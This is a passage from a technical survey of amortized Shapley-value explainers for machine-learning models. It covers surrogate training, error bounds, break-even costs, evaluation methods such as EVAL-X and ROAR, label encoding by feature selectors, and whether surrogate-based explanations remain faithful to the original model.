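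In the normalization experiment, the best census explainer's absolute errors added up to 0.086 per explanation, or about 0.007 per feature. For the bankruptcy data, the sum was 0.24, or about 0.0025 per feature. These errors are relative to the surrogate's Shapley values, so they do not include any error in the surrogate.

To test whether the speed-up came from the explainer or the surrogate, *FastSHAP* trained explainers on the marketing data with three value functions: the surrogate, marginal removal, and a fixed baseline with each feature's mean or most common value. In all three cases, the sampling methods needed at least 200 evaluations to match the explainer, and some needed nearly 1,000. So the reduction in evaluations per explanation comes from amortization and does not depend on how we remove features. The surrogate reduces the number of model calls needed for each evaluation.

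### An error bound and a test on images

For ViT Shapley, Covert and colleagues applied the same two stages to vision transformers. The explainer starts as a copy of the surrogate, with one attention layer and three fully connected layers added. It outputs one attribution for each patch and class. Starting from trained weights worked better than training from scratch, and updating the whole network worked better than training only the new layers.

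They also proved that a low loss guarantees accurate attributions. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the loss of the exact Shapley values and let $H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$. Write $\phi(g)$ for the Shapley values of the game that the surrogate defines. If the explainer's outputs satisfy efficiency, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(g)\rVert_2\bigr] \;\le\; \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\bigl(\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^*\bigr)}.$$

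The reason is that the loss is quadratic in the attributions. Let $e$ be the vector of errors for one input. The explainer's attributions and the exact ones have the same sum, so the errors add up to zero. Since the exact attributions minimize the loss among all attributions with that sum, the errors raise it only through a quadratic term:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Bigl[\bigl(\textstyle\sum_{i\in S} e_i\bigr)^2\Bigr] = \Pr(i \in S,\, j \notin S)\,\lVert e\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\lVert e\rVert_2^2}{2H_{d-1}}.$$

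The probability is the same for any two different features $i$ and $j$. Rearranging gives the squared error for one input. Averaging over inputs then gives the bound, because the mean distance is at most the square root of the mean squared distance.

In the two-feature example, $H_1 = 1$. Attributions of 0.35 and 0.15 have a loss of 0.0425, which is 0.0025 above the minimum. The formula gives a squared distance of 0.005, which matches the sum of the two squared errors, $0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.005$.

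For 196 patches, $H_{195}$ is about 5.85. An explainer whose loss is only 0.0001 above the minimum could still have an average distance of 0.034, or about 0.0024 per patch. That is about half the mean attribution per patch, 0.0046, for a prediction 0.9 above the average.

We cannot calculate the bound for a real explainer because $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown. But $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the same for all explainers trained on the same surrogate, so we can compare their accuracy by their losses on held-out images. Covert and colleagues chose their settings this way, without computing any Shapley values.

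The bound also says nothing about the surrogate. The distance to the Shapley values we actually want, those of the conditional expectation $v$, has two parts:

$$\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(v)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(g)\rVert_2 + \lVert \phi(g) - \phi(v)\rVert_2.$$

Better training of the explainer reduces only the first part. The imperfect surrogate from the previous section had Shapley values of 0.325 and 0.125 instead of 0.30 and 0.20. A perfect explainer for this surrogate reproduces those wrong values. Its loss is at the minimum and the bound is zero, but its distance from the correct values is 0.079.

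Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to near convergence on 100 random ImageNette photographs, which took between 30 minutes and 2 hours per image, even with paired sampling. They found that KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 evaluations to match one forward pass of the explainer, or about 40,000 with paired sampling.

These numbers reflect KernelSHAP's slow convergence with 196 patches as well as the explainer's accuracy. The explainer's attributions had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the converged ones for the image's true class, and nearly 0.7 for the other classes. At a correlation of 0.8, one set of attributions accounts for 64% of the variation in the other, which is enough to find the main regions of an image but not to rank patches with similar attributions.

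### How many explanations repay the training

An amortized explainer saves time only if we explain enough inputs to make up for its training. The break-even number is

$$n = \frac{\text{training time}}{\text{other method's time per input} - \text{explainer's time per input}}.$$

In *FastSHAP*, training took 693.57 minutes on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and 146.49 minutes on Imagenette, another image dataset. Explaining 1,000 images then took 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP, with hidden regions set to zero, took 453.69 minutes per 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 1,089.50 on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10, the explainer therefore saves 453.65 minutes per 1,000 images, which makes up for its training time after about 1,530 images.

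The same calculation for other methods gives:

| Alternative | Break-even, CIFAR-10 | Break-even, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,530 images | 135 images |
| DeepSHAP | 130,000 | 25,000 |
| SmoothGrad | 720,000 | 145,000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 800,000 | 166,000 |
| GradCAM | 2.0 million | 560,000 |

DeepSHAP is a faster approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. The last three methods compute attributions from the network's gradients and need no training. On CIFAR-10, the explainer is only about 20 milliseconds faster per image than GradCAM, so using it to explain all 60,000 images would save far less time than its training takes. The reason to prefer it over GradCAM therefore has to be the quality or meaning of its explanations.

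The break-even point against KernelSHAP depends on whether these training times include the surrogate. *FastSHAP* reports times for training "the surrogate and/or explainer models", depending on the method. It also timed KernelSHAP with the surrogate as its value function. This method has no explainer, so its training times of 362.03 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 73.22 on Imagenette must be for the surrogate alone. The explainer's longer times probably include the surrogate. If they do not, full training takes 1,056 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 220 on Imagenette, and the break-even point rises to about 2,330 and 200 images, respectively.

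If we want Shapley values based on the surrogate, both KernelSHAP and the explainer need it, so only the explainer's training is extra. On the likelier reading, that training takes about 332 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 73 on Imagenette. KernelSHAP with the surrogate took 460.10 minutes per 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 586.12 on Imagenette, so the explainer saves time overall after about 720 and 125 images, respectively.

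All these numbers are rough. The two datasets have images of the same size, and the networks are of the same type, so KernelSHAP should take about equally long on each, but its times differ by a factor of 2.4. The difference in training times is easier to explain, since CIFAR-10 has about five times as many training images.

The comparison also doesn't hold accuracy or the number of evaluations equal across methods. *FastSHAP* ran KernelSHAP with its default settings. For 196 regions, the default is 2,440 evaluations per image, according to *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024). That is about a fiftieth of what KernelSHAP needed to match ViT Shapley. At equal accuracy, KernelSHAP would probably take much longer, and the explainer would make up its training time after fewer images.

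ViT Shapley allows a rough estimate of how many images must be explained before training an explainer takes less time than running KernelSHAP to the same accuracy. Training the explainer took about 19 hours for ImageNette and 60 hours for the larger X-ray dataset, MURA, on a machine with two GPUs, not counting the surrogate's training. Each explanation then takes about 10 milliseconds. At roughly 10,000 evaluations per minute, KernelSHAP needs about 4 minutes per image to match the explainer's accuracy with paired sampling, and 12 without. The 19 hours of training therefore equal the time KernelSHAP takes to explain about 285 images, or 95 without paired sampling. If KernelSHAP used only one GPU, both numbers double when the comparison is in GPU time. The surrogate's training time doesn't affect the comparison, because KernelSHAP used the same surrogate.

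Each new version of $f$ needs a new surrogate and therefore a new explainer, so a company that updates its classifier every month has to reach the break-even number every month. Starting from the previous networks' weights should shorten the training, but someone still has to check both networks against the new model.

### Training on noisy Shapley values

Like *FastSHAP*, *Stochastic Amortization* trains an explainer without exact Shapley values. It precomputes quick, inaccurate estimates of them and uses these as training targets. If the estimates are correct on average, their random errors average out in training, just as random variation does when a surrogate learns from individual outputs of $f$. This noise slows training but doesn't change the optimum, whereas systematic error shifts the optimum and can't be corrected with more data.

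The experiments used a vision transformer on ImageNette. The explainer was trained on one KernelSHAP estimate per image, computed from only 512 evaluations in the noisiest case. Its outputs were much closer to the correct values than those estimates were, and about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 evaluations. When the training estimates came from SGD-Shapley, which has a systematic error, the explainer was inaccurate, as the theory predicts.

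This approach also changes the break-even calculation, because the estimates used for training are already explanations of the training images. In one test, KernelSHAP used 2,440 evaluations per image, while the amortized version used 2,257 and spent the remaining computation on training the explainer. The amortized version was more accurate for every dataset size tested, from 250 to 10,000 images. Anyone already planning to run KernelSHAP on a few hundred images can therefore improve the results by fitting an explainer to them, with little extra computation. At equal computation, the amortized version was about as accurate as *FastSHAP*.

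A surrogate is optional, since the method only needs some way to compute predictions from partial inputs. If we use one, its errors are systematic, so the targets are correct on average for the surrogate's Shapley values but not for those of $v$. Averaging over more images does not correct this.

*FW-Shapley* keeps the surrogate but estimates weighted Shapley values, which can emphasize small or large feature sets but give up the efficiency axiom. The paper derives a least-squares loss similar to *FastSHAP*'s, but the derivation is approximate because it assumes that neighboring set sizes have nearly equal weights. Its explainer took 1.42 seconds per 1,000 images, the same as *FastSHAP*, while GradCAM took 17.89 seconds.

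### Explaining agents that keep learning

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) extends the two stages to agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in the current state. The features are what the agent observes, such as the guesses and clues in the code-breaking game Mastermind. To explain why the agent chose an action, Beechey and Şimşek first train a surrogate of the policy on states with hidden features, then train an explainer on the surrogate.

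One version of Mastermind, with only 53 states and eight features, is small enough to compute all the correct values. An explainer trained with the surrogate was less accurate there than the same explainer trained with the exact value function, which confirms experimentally that the surrogate's errors carry over to the explainer.

The surrogate also took up most of the training. In three much larger versions, with 24 to 36 features, it needed 1.1 to 1.3 million updates, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 million for the explainer. This makes sense because the surrogate has to learn a value for every observed set, while the explainer learns only one value per feature.

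Beechey and Şimşek therefore tested training the explainer without the surrogate. For each observed set, they draw a random state that shares the visible features and use the policy's output for that state as the target. A single draw is a very noisy estimate of $v(S)$ but correct on average, so the explainer's optimum is unchanged. In the small game, this halved the total training time, and the explainer was as accurate as one trained on the exact value function.

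They expect the method to extend to ordinary prediction models. This requires finding inputs that share the visible values, which is easy in a game with 53 states but rarely possible with continuous features. Using only the input itself would give every feature the same credit, as shown above, and a generative model would need its own training.

An agent's policy changes throughout its training, so retraining the surrogate and explainer from scratch after every change is impractical. Beechey and Şimşek instead updated both alongside the policy. With one or two updates per policy update, the explanations became much less accurate whenever the policy changed quickly. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed relatively low. This suggests that explanations can stay accurate as a model changes, but only if the surrogate and explainer are updated several times for each model update.

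### Combining the networks

The standard pipeline needs three networks of similar size: $f$, the surrogate and the explainer. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) replaces the last two with small side networks attached to a frozen $f$. Each is a narrow transformer, typically an eighth of $f$'s width, that takes the output of each of $f$'s layers as input. The method, AutoGnothi, first trains one side network as the surrogate, using the same masked inputs and KL divergence as ViT Shapley, and then trains the other as the explainer.

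For a standard vision transformer on ImageNette, the savings compared with ViT Shapley were:

| | ViT Shapley | AutoGnothi |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable weights, surrogate | 85.8 million | 2.2 million |
| Training memory, surrogate | 1,312 MB | 364 MB |
| Trainable weights, explainer | 104.7 million | 2.4 million |
| Training memory, explainer | 1,600 MB | 367 MB |
| Time to predict and explain | 94.9 ms | 52.9 ms |

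The last row is lower because the explainer reuses what $f$ computed for its prediction. The two methods' explanations had similar scores, although the scores came from surrogates rather than exact Shapley values.

Unlike the linear correction of Sridhar and colleagues, a side network can use evidence in $f$'s inner layers that the final outputs do not reflect. But it needs access to those layers, so it cannot explain a model that is available only through a web interface.

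*Gnothi Seauton* also offers a proof that the small surrogate can match a fully trained one. Its bound on the KL divergence shrinks to zero with enough training, but the actual divergence cannot fall below the loss floor, so the bound can apply at most to the excess above that floor. Even then, it would not show that a small network's best result equals a large network's. The accuracy measurements are better evidence. The original classifier was correct on 99.4% of complete ImageNette images. On masked images, the small surrogate was correct 99.6% of the time and the full-sized one 99.4%.

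Two simpler designs also gave worse explanations in the paper's tests. One trained only a new output layer on top of the frozen $f$. The other trained a single network to predict and explain at the same time. This lowered prediction accuracy by 4%, because the two tasks called for conflicting changes to the weights, and it also changed the model that the explanations were supposed to describe.

AutoGnothi also explained a version of the language model BERT that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The surrogate had 7.2 million trainable weights instead of 109.5 million, and predicting and explaining together took 29% less time. A classifier with a fixed set of outputs is much easier to explain than a model that writes text, where each new word is another prediction to explain.

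*Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues, 2025) uses a single network to both predict and explain. Its method, ViaSHAP, outputs one attribution per feature and class, then sums each class's attributions to get the prediction. The training loss combines the usual prediction error with *FastSHAP*'s squared error, where $v(S)$ is the network's own prediction with hidden features set to a baseline value. ViaSHAP therefore needs no surrogate or separate explainer.

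On 25 tabular datasets, the best version of ViaSHAP predicted about as well as XGBoost and random forests, two standard methods based on decision trees. It used Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. Versions with ordinary neural networks predicted less well. ViaSHAP's attributions were also closer to its own Shapley values than the attributions from a *FastSHAP* explainer trained on the same model.

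That comparison somewhat favors ViaSHAP. A separate explainer has to fit whatever value function it is given, while ViaSHAP can also lower its loss by making its predictions on masked inputs easier to explain. Its Shapley values also depend on the choice of baseline, unlike those from a surrogate. Most importantly, ViaSHAP replaces $f$ instead of explaining it, so it is an option for someone about to train a new model but cannot explain one already in use.

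## Using a surrogate to score explanations

Comparing an explainer with converged Shapley values takes a lot of computation and makes sense only for methods that estimate Shapley values. To compare these methods with others, researchers usually test how the explanations rank features. They hide the highest-ranked features first and measure how far the prediction falls. They also start from an empty input and reveal the highest-ranked features first to measure how fast the prediction rises. The score is the area under the resulting curve, which should be low when hiding features (deletion or exclusion) and high when revealing them (insertion or inclusion).

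For the two binary features that agree in 90% of rows, with $f(x) = x_1$ and the row $(1,1)$, hiding $x_1$ first lowers the surrogate's prediction from 1 to 0.9, and then hiding $x_2$ lowers it to 0.5. Hiding $x_2$ first leaves the prediction at 1, and then hiding $x_1$ lowers it to 0.5. The areas under these two deletion curves are 0.825 and 0.875. A smaller area is better, so an explanation that correctly ranks $x_1$ first gets the better score.

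On a real model, this test needs predictions from partial inputs, just as the explanations do.

### Zeroing, retraining and evaluators

The simplest test sets the hidden pixels to zero and runs $f$. But the prediction may fall because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. In the brain scan example, an explanation that ranked the irrelevant patches first would get an excellent deletion score, because blacking them out flips the label.

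ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", trains a new classifier on masked images so that it isn't tested on inputs unlike its training data. For each explanation method, it hides the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains the classifier and measures its accuracy. Each number of hidden pixels needs its own training run. Covert and colleagues tested eleven numbers for their vision transformers, so full retraining takes eleven runs per explanation method.

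A masked-input evaluator is trained only once. Like a surrogate, it learns from random masks, and it can then score any explanation at any number of hidden features. It is faster than ROAR, and training on random masks also avoids a flaw in ROAR's retraining.

### How a mask can give away the answer

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found this flaw in feature selectors such as L2X and INVASE. These methods train a selector, which sees the whole input, together with a predictor, which sees only the selected features, and reward both for correct predictions. L2X limits how many features the selector can choose, while INVASE penalizes each one it chooses.

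When Jethani and colleagues allowed L2X a single pixel per image, it classified 96.0% of MNIST digits correctly. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had already classified the digit, and its choice of pixel conveyed the answer, which Jethani and colleagues call encoding.

A selector can pass the label to the predictor through a single uninformative pixel. Suppose the images are 3s and 8s, equally common, and the top-left pixel is black in all of them. The selector shows that pixel if the image is an 8 and shows nothing if it is a 3. The predictor learns that a visible corner means 8 and reaches 100% accuracy, even though a black corner is equally likely in either digit.

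This solution even scores better in training when there is a penalty of $\lambda$ per visible pixel. A selector that shows the pixels where the digits differ might need three of them, for a penalty of $3\lambda$ per image, while the encoding selector reaches the same accuracy with an average penalty of $0.5\lambda$. Jethani and colleagues proved more generally that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a penalty never shows more than one feature. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 785 masks have at most one visible pixel, and ten of those masks are enough to encode the ten digits. With up to two visible pixels there are 307,721 masks, enough to encode finely graded probabilities as well.

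Bayes' rule shows where the extra accuracy comes from. For a label $y$ and an observed set $S$,

$$P(y \mid x_S, S) = P(y \mid x_S)\cdot\frac{P(S \mid x_S, y)}{P(S \mid x_S)}.$$

The first factor reflects what the visible values reveal about the label, and the fraction reflects what the choice of mask adds. For an image of an 8 with the corner visible, the first factor is 0.5. The selector shows the corner in every 8 but in only half of all images, so the fraction is 2 and the product is 1.

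If we draw masks at random, independently of the input, the fraction is always 1. A predictor trained on such masks outputs 0.5 when it receives the black corner. A selector that must use this predictor gains nothing by showing the corner and still incurs the penalty, so it can only do better by showing pixels whose values are informative.

A selector trained jointly with its predictor can also leave out features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, makes heart imaging the relevant evidence, while a normal level might make a chest X-ray more useful. The selector can show the relevant image and hide the troponin level, because the predictor can infer from the choice of image whether the level is abnormal.

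### EVAL-X and REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues used random masks in two methods, EVAL-X and REAL-X. EVAL-X learns to predict the true label from inputs in which each feature is hidden with probability 1/2. An explanation's score is EVAL-X's accuracy when given only the features that the explanation selects. REAL-X is a selector trained with a predictor of the same kind and penalized for each feature it leaves visible. As a control, they built BASE-X, which uses REAL-X's optimization method but trains its selector and predictor jointly.

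On MNIST, they chose for each method the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of a model that sees the whole image:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance, about 10% for ten digits. BASE-X uses the same optimization method as REAL-X but does far worse, so the joint training causes the gap.

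Random masks alone do not explain why REAL-X also loses seven points. Its predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective and would be identical at the optimum. But training rewards the selector for raising its own predictor's score, even by exploiting that predictor's mistakes, and a separately trained evaluator makes different mistakes. This probably explains the difference in scores, and it is a good reason not to score an explanation with the network that helped produce it.

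The chest X-ray experiment used 5,600 images, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. L2X, INVASE, BASE-X and REAL-X were all at least 73% accurate with their own predictors, compared with 78% for a model that saw the complete images. With EVAL-X, accuracy fell to 54.0% for L2X, 52.3% for INVASE and 51.7% for BASE-X, little better than guessing. REAL-X did better than all three.

Two radiologists then ranked the methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the visible regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. The methods appeared in random order, and ties were allowed. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57). This result does not depend on any evaluator network. But the radiologists judged whether the regions were useful to a doctor, and a model may rely on something else. Covert and colleagues avoided comparisons with human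 annotations because such comparisons test what a model should depend on rather than what it does depend on.

In the synthetic experiments, Jethani and colleagues knew which features mattered. Each of three datasets had eleven features, and the sign of the eleventh determined which of two groups of the other features produced the label. REAL-X selected the eleventh feature every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the method and dataset. REAL-X also found at least 93% of the relevant features, compared with at most 86% for those methods, although it selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did.

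These datasets were small enough for Jethani and colleagues to check EVAL-X's accuracy. They trained 2,048 separate models, one for each set of observed features, and used them to score the selections again by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher predicted probability than a random negative one. EVAL-X's scores were too low by at most 0.027, but this was enough to reverse the order of L2X and INVASE on one dataset, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little.

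### What a random-mask evaluator can miss

EVAL-X detects encoding when the visible values are uninformative, as with the black corner, but it can miss encoding when they are partly informative. Suppose three independent binary features are each 1 half the time, and the label equals $x_2$ if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_3$ if $x_1 = 0$. A selector shows only $x_2$ in the first case and only $x_3$ in the second. When $x_2 = 1$ is visible, the evaluator gives label 1 a probability of 0.75, because the label is certain to be 1 in the half of cases where $x_1 = 1$ and is a coin flip in the rest. It therefore predicts 1, which is correct. Its predictions are also correct for every other input, so the selector gets a perfect accuracy score without ever showing $x_1$, the feature that matters for every prediction.

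The omission does show up in the evaluator's probabilities, since also showing $x_1$ would raise the probability from 0.75 to 1. The synthetic results are similar. On one dataset, L2X selected the eleventh feature in only 24% of cases, but its EVAL-X accuracy was 68.4%, almost the same as REAL-X's 68.6%. The difference was clearer in AUROC, which uses the probabilities, with 0.742 for L2X and 0.774 for REAL-X.

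In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a definition that covers both kinds of encoding. An explanation encodes if the label still depends on which features it selected once we know their values. In the formula above, this means the fraction differs from 1. For the three-feature selector, a visible $x_2 = 1$ gives a probability of 0.75, but knowing that the selector chose $x_2$ raises it to 1. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations written by a large language model.

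*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easy it is to get a high EVAL-X score on purpose. For a dataset of movie reviews, it constructs "explanations" from $f$'s predicted labels alone. One version scores words by how strongly they are associated with the predicted label. With only ten words per review, its EVAL-X accuracy was 83.7%, high enough to pass the paper's test for encoding. Such words may well predict the label, but they were chosen without any information about how $f$ reached it.

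EVAL-X cannot detect this because it is trained on true labels. In the earlier case where $f(x) = x_1$ but the true label always equals $x_2$, label training gives 0.9 with only $x_1$ visible and 1 with only $x_2$ visible. This reverses the order of the deletion scores, where lower is better. Ranking $x_1$ first gets 0.875 and ranking $x_2$ first gets 0.825, so the explanation that is wrong about $f$ scores better.

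### Scores for Shapley explanations of images

*FastSHAP* therefore trains its evaluator on $f$'s outputs instead of the labels. It scores explanations of 1,000 images in each of two datasets by how often the evaluator's top class on the masked image agrees with $f$'s on the complete one:

| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | Imagenette exclusion | Imagenette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
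| *FastSHAP* explainer | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, zeroed pixels | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| KernelSHAP, surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The two KernelSHAP rows use the same estimator with different value functions. Using a surrogate instead of zeroing pixels improved all four scores by more than their margins of error of 0.01 or 0.02.

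The scores are less useful for comparing estimates of the same Shapley values. The explainer and KernelSHAP with the surrogate both estimate the surrogate's Shapley values, so they would get the same scores if both were accurate. But the explainer is clearly better on exclusion and KernelSHAP on inclusion, so one of the scores must rank the less accurate estimates higher. That score is probably inclusion, because with its default settings KernelSHAP is far from convergence for images of this size.

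### When the evaluator resembles the value function

The surrogate's advantage over zeroed pixels is also partly circular, because *FastSHAP* trains the evaluator like the surrogate, to reproduce $f$'s outputs from masked images, and changes only the mask distribution. KernelSHAP with the surrogate therefore explains almost the same function that the evaluator computes, whereas KernelSHAP with zeroed pixels explains how $f$ responds to zeroed pixels, which the evaluator does not measure. Scoring both by running $f$ on zeroed images might well reverse their ranking.

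This is not a problem if we have already decided that the conditional expectation is the right value function, because the scores then correctly penalize a method that estimates something else. But the scores cannot be evidence for that decision. They can also hide errors that the surrogate and the evaluator share. Suppose both networks overestimate the probability of a tumor whenever a hospital's logo is visible on a scan. The surrogate will give the logo a high Shapley value, the evaluator's prediction will fall when we hide the logo, and the explanation will score well even though both networks are wrong.

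In ViT Shapley's main tests, the circularity is complete. Covert and colleagues computed insertion and deletion with the same surrogate that served as the explainer's value function, because it was their best approximation to removing information from $f$. These are some of the scores for the images' true classes:

| Method | ImageNette insertion | ImageNette deletion | MURA insertion | MURA deletion |
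|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| LRP | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| GradCAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

RISE averages predictions over many random masks, and LRP traces the prediction back through the network's layers. ViT Shapley scores best in every comparison, by a wide margin on deletion. The ImageNette insertion scores are close because a few patches in any order are enough to recognize a large object. RISE computes its explanations with zeroed pixels, so some of its deficit may come from the mismatch with the surrogate.

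Covert and colleagues also report faithfulness, the correlation between the summed attributions of the hidden patches and the resulting fall in the prediction. This is even closer to what the explainer learns in training. By efficiency, the attributions of hidden and visible patches add up to a fixed total, so

$$\underbrace{v(\{1,\dots,d\}) - v(S) - \sum_{i \notin S}\phi_i}_{\text{mismatch in the faithfulness test}} = -\Bigl(\underbrace{v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i}_{\text{error in the training loss}}\Bigr).$$

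ViT Shapley's explainer is trained to minimize the right-hand side, so it should do well on faithfulness. On ImageNette, its lead for the true class was within the margin of error, at 0.711 compared with 0.705 for LRP. Its lead was large for the other classes, where it scored 0.672 and the next best method scored 0.294. Most other methods had strongly negative scores there because their explanations hardly changed from class to class.

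To test whether the results depended on the surrogate, Covert and colleagues removed ImageNette patches in order of importance and measured accuracy in four ways:

- with the surrogate itself
- with a separate evaluator trained on labels and random masks, like EVAL-X
- with a classifier retrained on the masked images, as in ROAR
- with a retrained classifier that had no positional embeddings, the part of each token that records where its patch was in the image

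ViT Shapley scored best with both the surrogate and the separate evaluator. The separate evaluator is the more convincing test because its errors are less likely to match the surrogate's. The evaluator's use of labels matters little here, since vision transformers classify almost all ImageNette images correctly. On a harder dataset, it could give a low score to a correct explanation of $f$'s mistakes, as in the two-feature example.

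Retraining reversed the result, with several other methods now lowering accuracy faster than ViT Shapley. Covert and colleagues think this is because the positions of the deleted patches leaked information. If an explanation accurately covers an object, deleting its top-ranked patches leaves a hole in the shape of the object, and a retrained classifier can learn to recognize the hole. Accuracy then stays high, which makes a good explanation look bad in a deletion test, whereas the leak in L2X made a bad explanation look good.

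The test without positional embeddings supports this explanation. The classifier could no longer tell where the holes were, and ViT Shapley again lowered accuracy fastest when only a few patches were missing. But such a classifier also cannot use the arrangement of the visible patches, so removing the embeddings does more than stop the leak. Another possible source of leakage is that the masks came from explanations of each image's true class, including in the test set. This would affect ViT Shapley more than methods whose explanations hardly differ between classes.

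ROAR also has a more general bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that attributions with less information about the model can get better ROAR scores. In its experiments, simple processing that ignored the model often improved the scores, apparently by blurring the attributions. A reversal under ROAR is therefore weak evidence against ViT Shapley.

### Scores and human decisions

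Even a sound score for faithfulness to $f$ does not measure whether an explanation helps its reader. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this in 2026 with eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in hidden features. They trained an amortized explainer for each version so that speed and implementation would not affect the comparison. The study covered five datasets on health, credit, income and card fraud, with a logistic regression and a tree-based model for each.

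The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. For each case they saw the model's risk score, usually with a chart of the four largest attributions and short written reasons. They decided whether the case was risky and rated their confidence and the explanation's clarity. The explanation version varied at random, and some cases had no explanation, as a control.

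No version measurably improved the accuracy of decisions. The estimated odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times those without an explanation, with standard errors of about 0.2, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Confidence did rise. With conditional Shapley values, the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those without an explanation, while the odds of a correct decision were nearly the same (0.99 times). Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that explanations may lead people to trust a model more without improving their decisions.

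The scores predicted clarity poorly. Shapley values with a baseline of zero had the best deletion score, and a version that draws its filler values only from cases with certain model outputs had the best insertion score, but participants rated both as more confusing than average. The clearest version fills in each hidden feature independently, ignoring all correlations, and its scores were unremarkable. Across individual cases, none of the standard metrics predicted higher clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on fewer features were associated with lower confidence.

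The study did not include a masked-input surrogate. Its conditional version averaged $f$ over 100 background rows, giving more weight to those near the case in question, and its explainer identified the most important feature only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal removal. A better estimate of the same values might have affected the participants differently. The study also does not show that deletion and insertion fail to measure faithfulness, because an explanation can be accurate and still confusing. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues recommend using such scores to debug explanations and testing whether the explanations are useful to the people who will rely on them.

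## Whether the explanation still describes the original model

An explanation built on a surrogate is computed from $g$'s outputs, but people want it to describe $f$. Critics raise three objections. The surrogate may copy $f$ inaccurately. Even a perfect surrogate gives credit to features that $f$ ignores. And a surrogate contains no information about what $f$ does on inputs unlike the surrogate's training data. Longer training can help only with the first problem.

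### Disagreement on complete inputs

We can measure the copying error directly on complete inputs. Nothing is hidden, so the correct output is $f(x)$, and the difference $r = f(x) - g(x)$ is entirely $g$'s error. If we don't correct for it, the attributions add up to $g(x)$ minus the average prediction, which is $r$ less than $f(x)$ minus that average.

This error can be very small. Richman and Wüthrich tested both networks on French drivers held out of training. Predicting the average claim rate for everyone gave a loss of 25.445. The original model $f$ reduced this to 23.849, and the surrogate $g$, with all features visible, to 23.847. On the training data, $g$ was slightly worse than $f$ (23.802 against 23.777). Richman and Wüthrich take this as a sign that $f$ had overfitted a little and that random masking made $g$ less prone to overfitting.

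Two models can be equally accurate and still make different predictions for the same driver, so Richman and Wüthrich also plot $g$'s predictions against $f$'s, driver by driver. Anyone who publishes surrogate-based explanations could report the typical size of $r$ on new rows, preferably separately for each important group of people.

A surrogate can also agree closely with $f$ on average yet lose whatever makes $f$ better than a simpler model. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied simple models fitted to the outputs of regression networks. Some matched their network closely but lost its advantage in accuracy, and several predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Masked-input surrogates are far more flexible, but it is still worth checking whether they predict the data better than a simpler model does. Richman and Wüthrich's surrogate does, keeping all of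 $f$'s improvement over predicting the average.

A surrogate's agreement with $f$ on complete inputs is weak evidence that it handles masked inputs well. A surrogate that starts as a copy of $f$ agrees with it perfectly on complete inputs before any training on masked ones, but its outputs for masked inputs may be meaningless at that stage.

Using $f(x)$ itself as the value of the full set corrects the sum, but it only moves the mismatch into the last step, when the final feature appears. Each feature comes last in $1/d$ of the orderings, so its attribution becomes

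$$\phi_i(g) + \frac{r}{d}.$$

Even features that have nothing to do with the disagreement get a share of $r$.

For example, suppose a credit model has ten independent features, and an applicant's recent bankruptcy adds 0.10 to the predicted risk, whatever the other features are. The surrogate ignores the bankruptcy column but is otherwise perfect, so the bankruptcy's attribution is 0 instead of the correct 0.10. After we substitute $f(x)$, the bankruptcy's attribution rises to only 0.01, and each of the other nine features also gains 0.01. The total is now correct, which hides the error, so anyone who makes this substitution should also report $r$.

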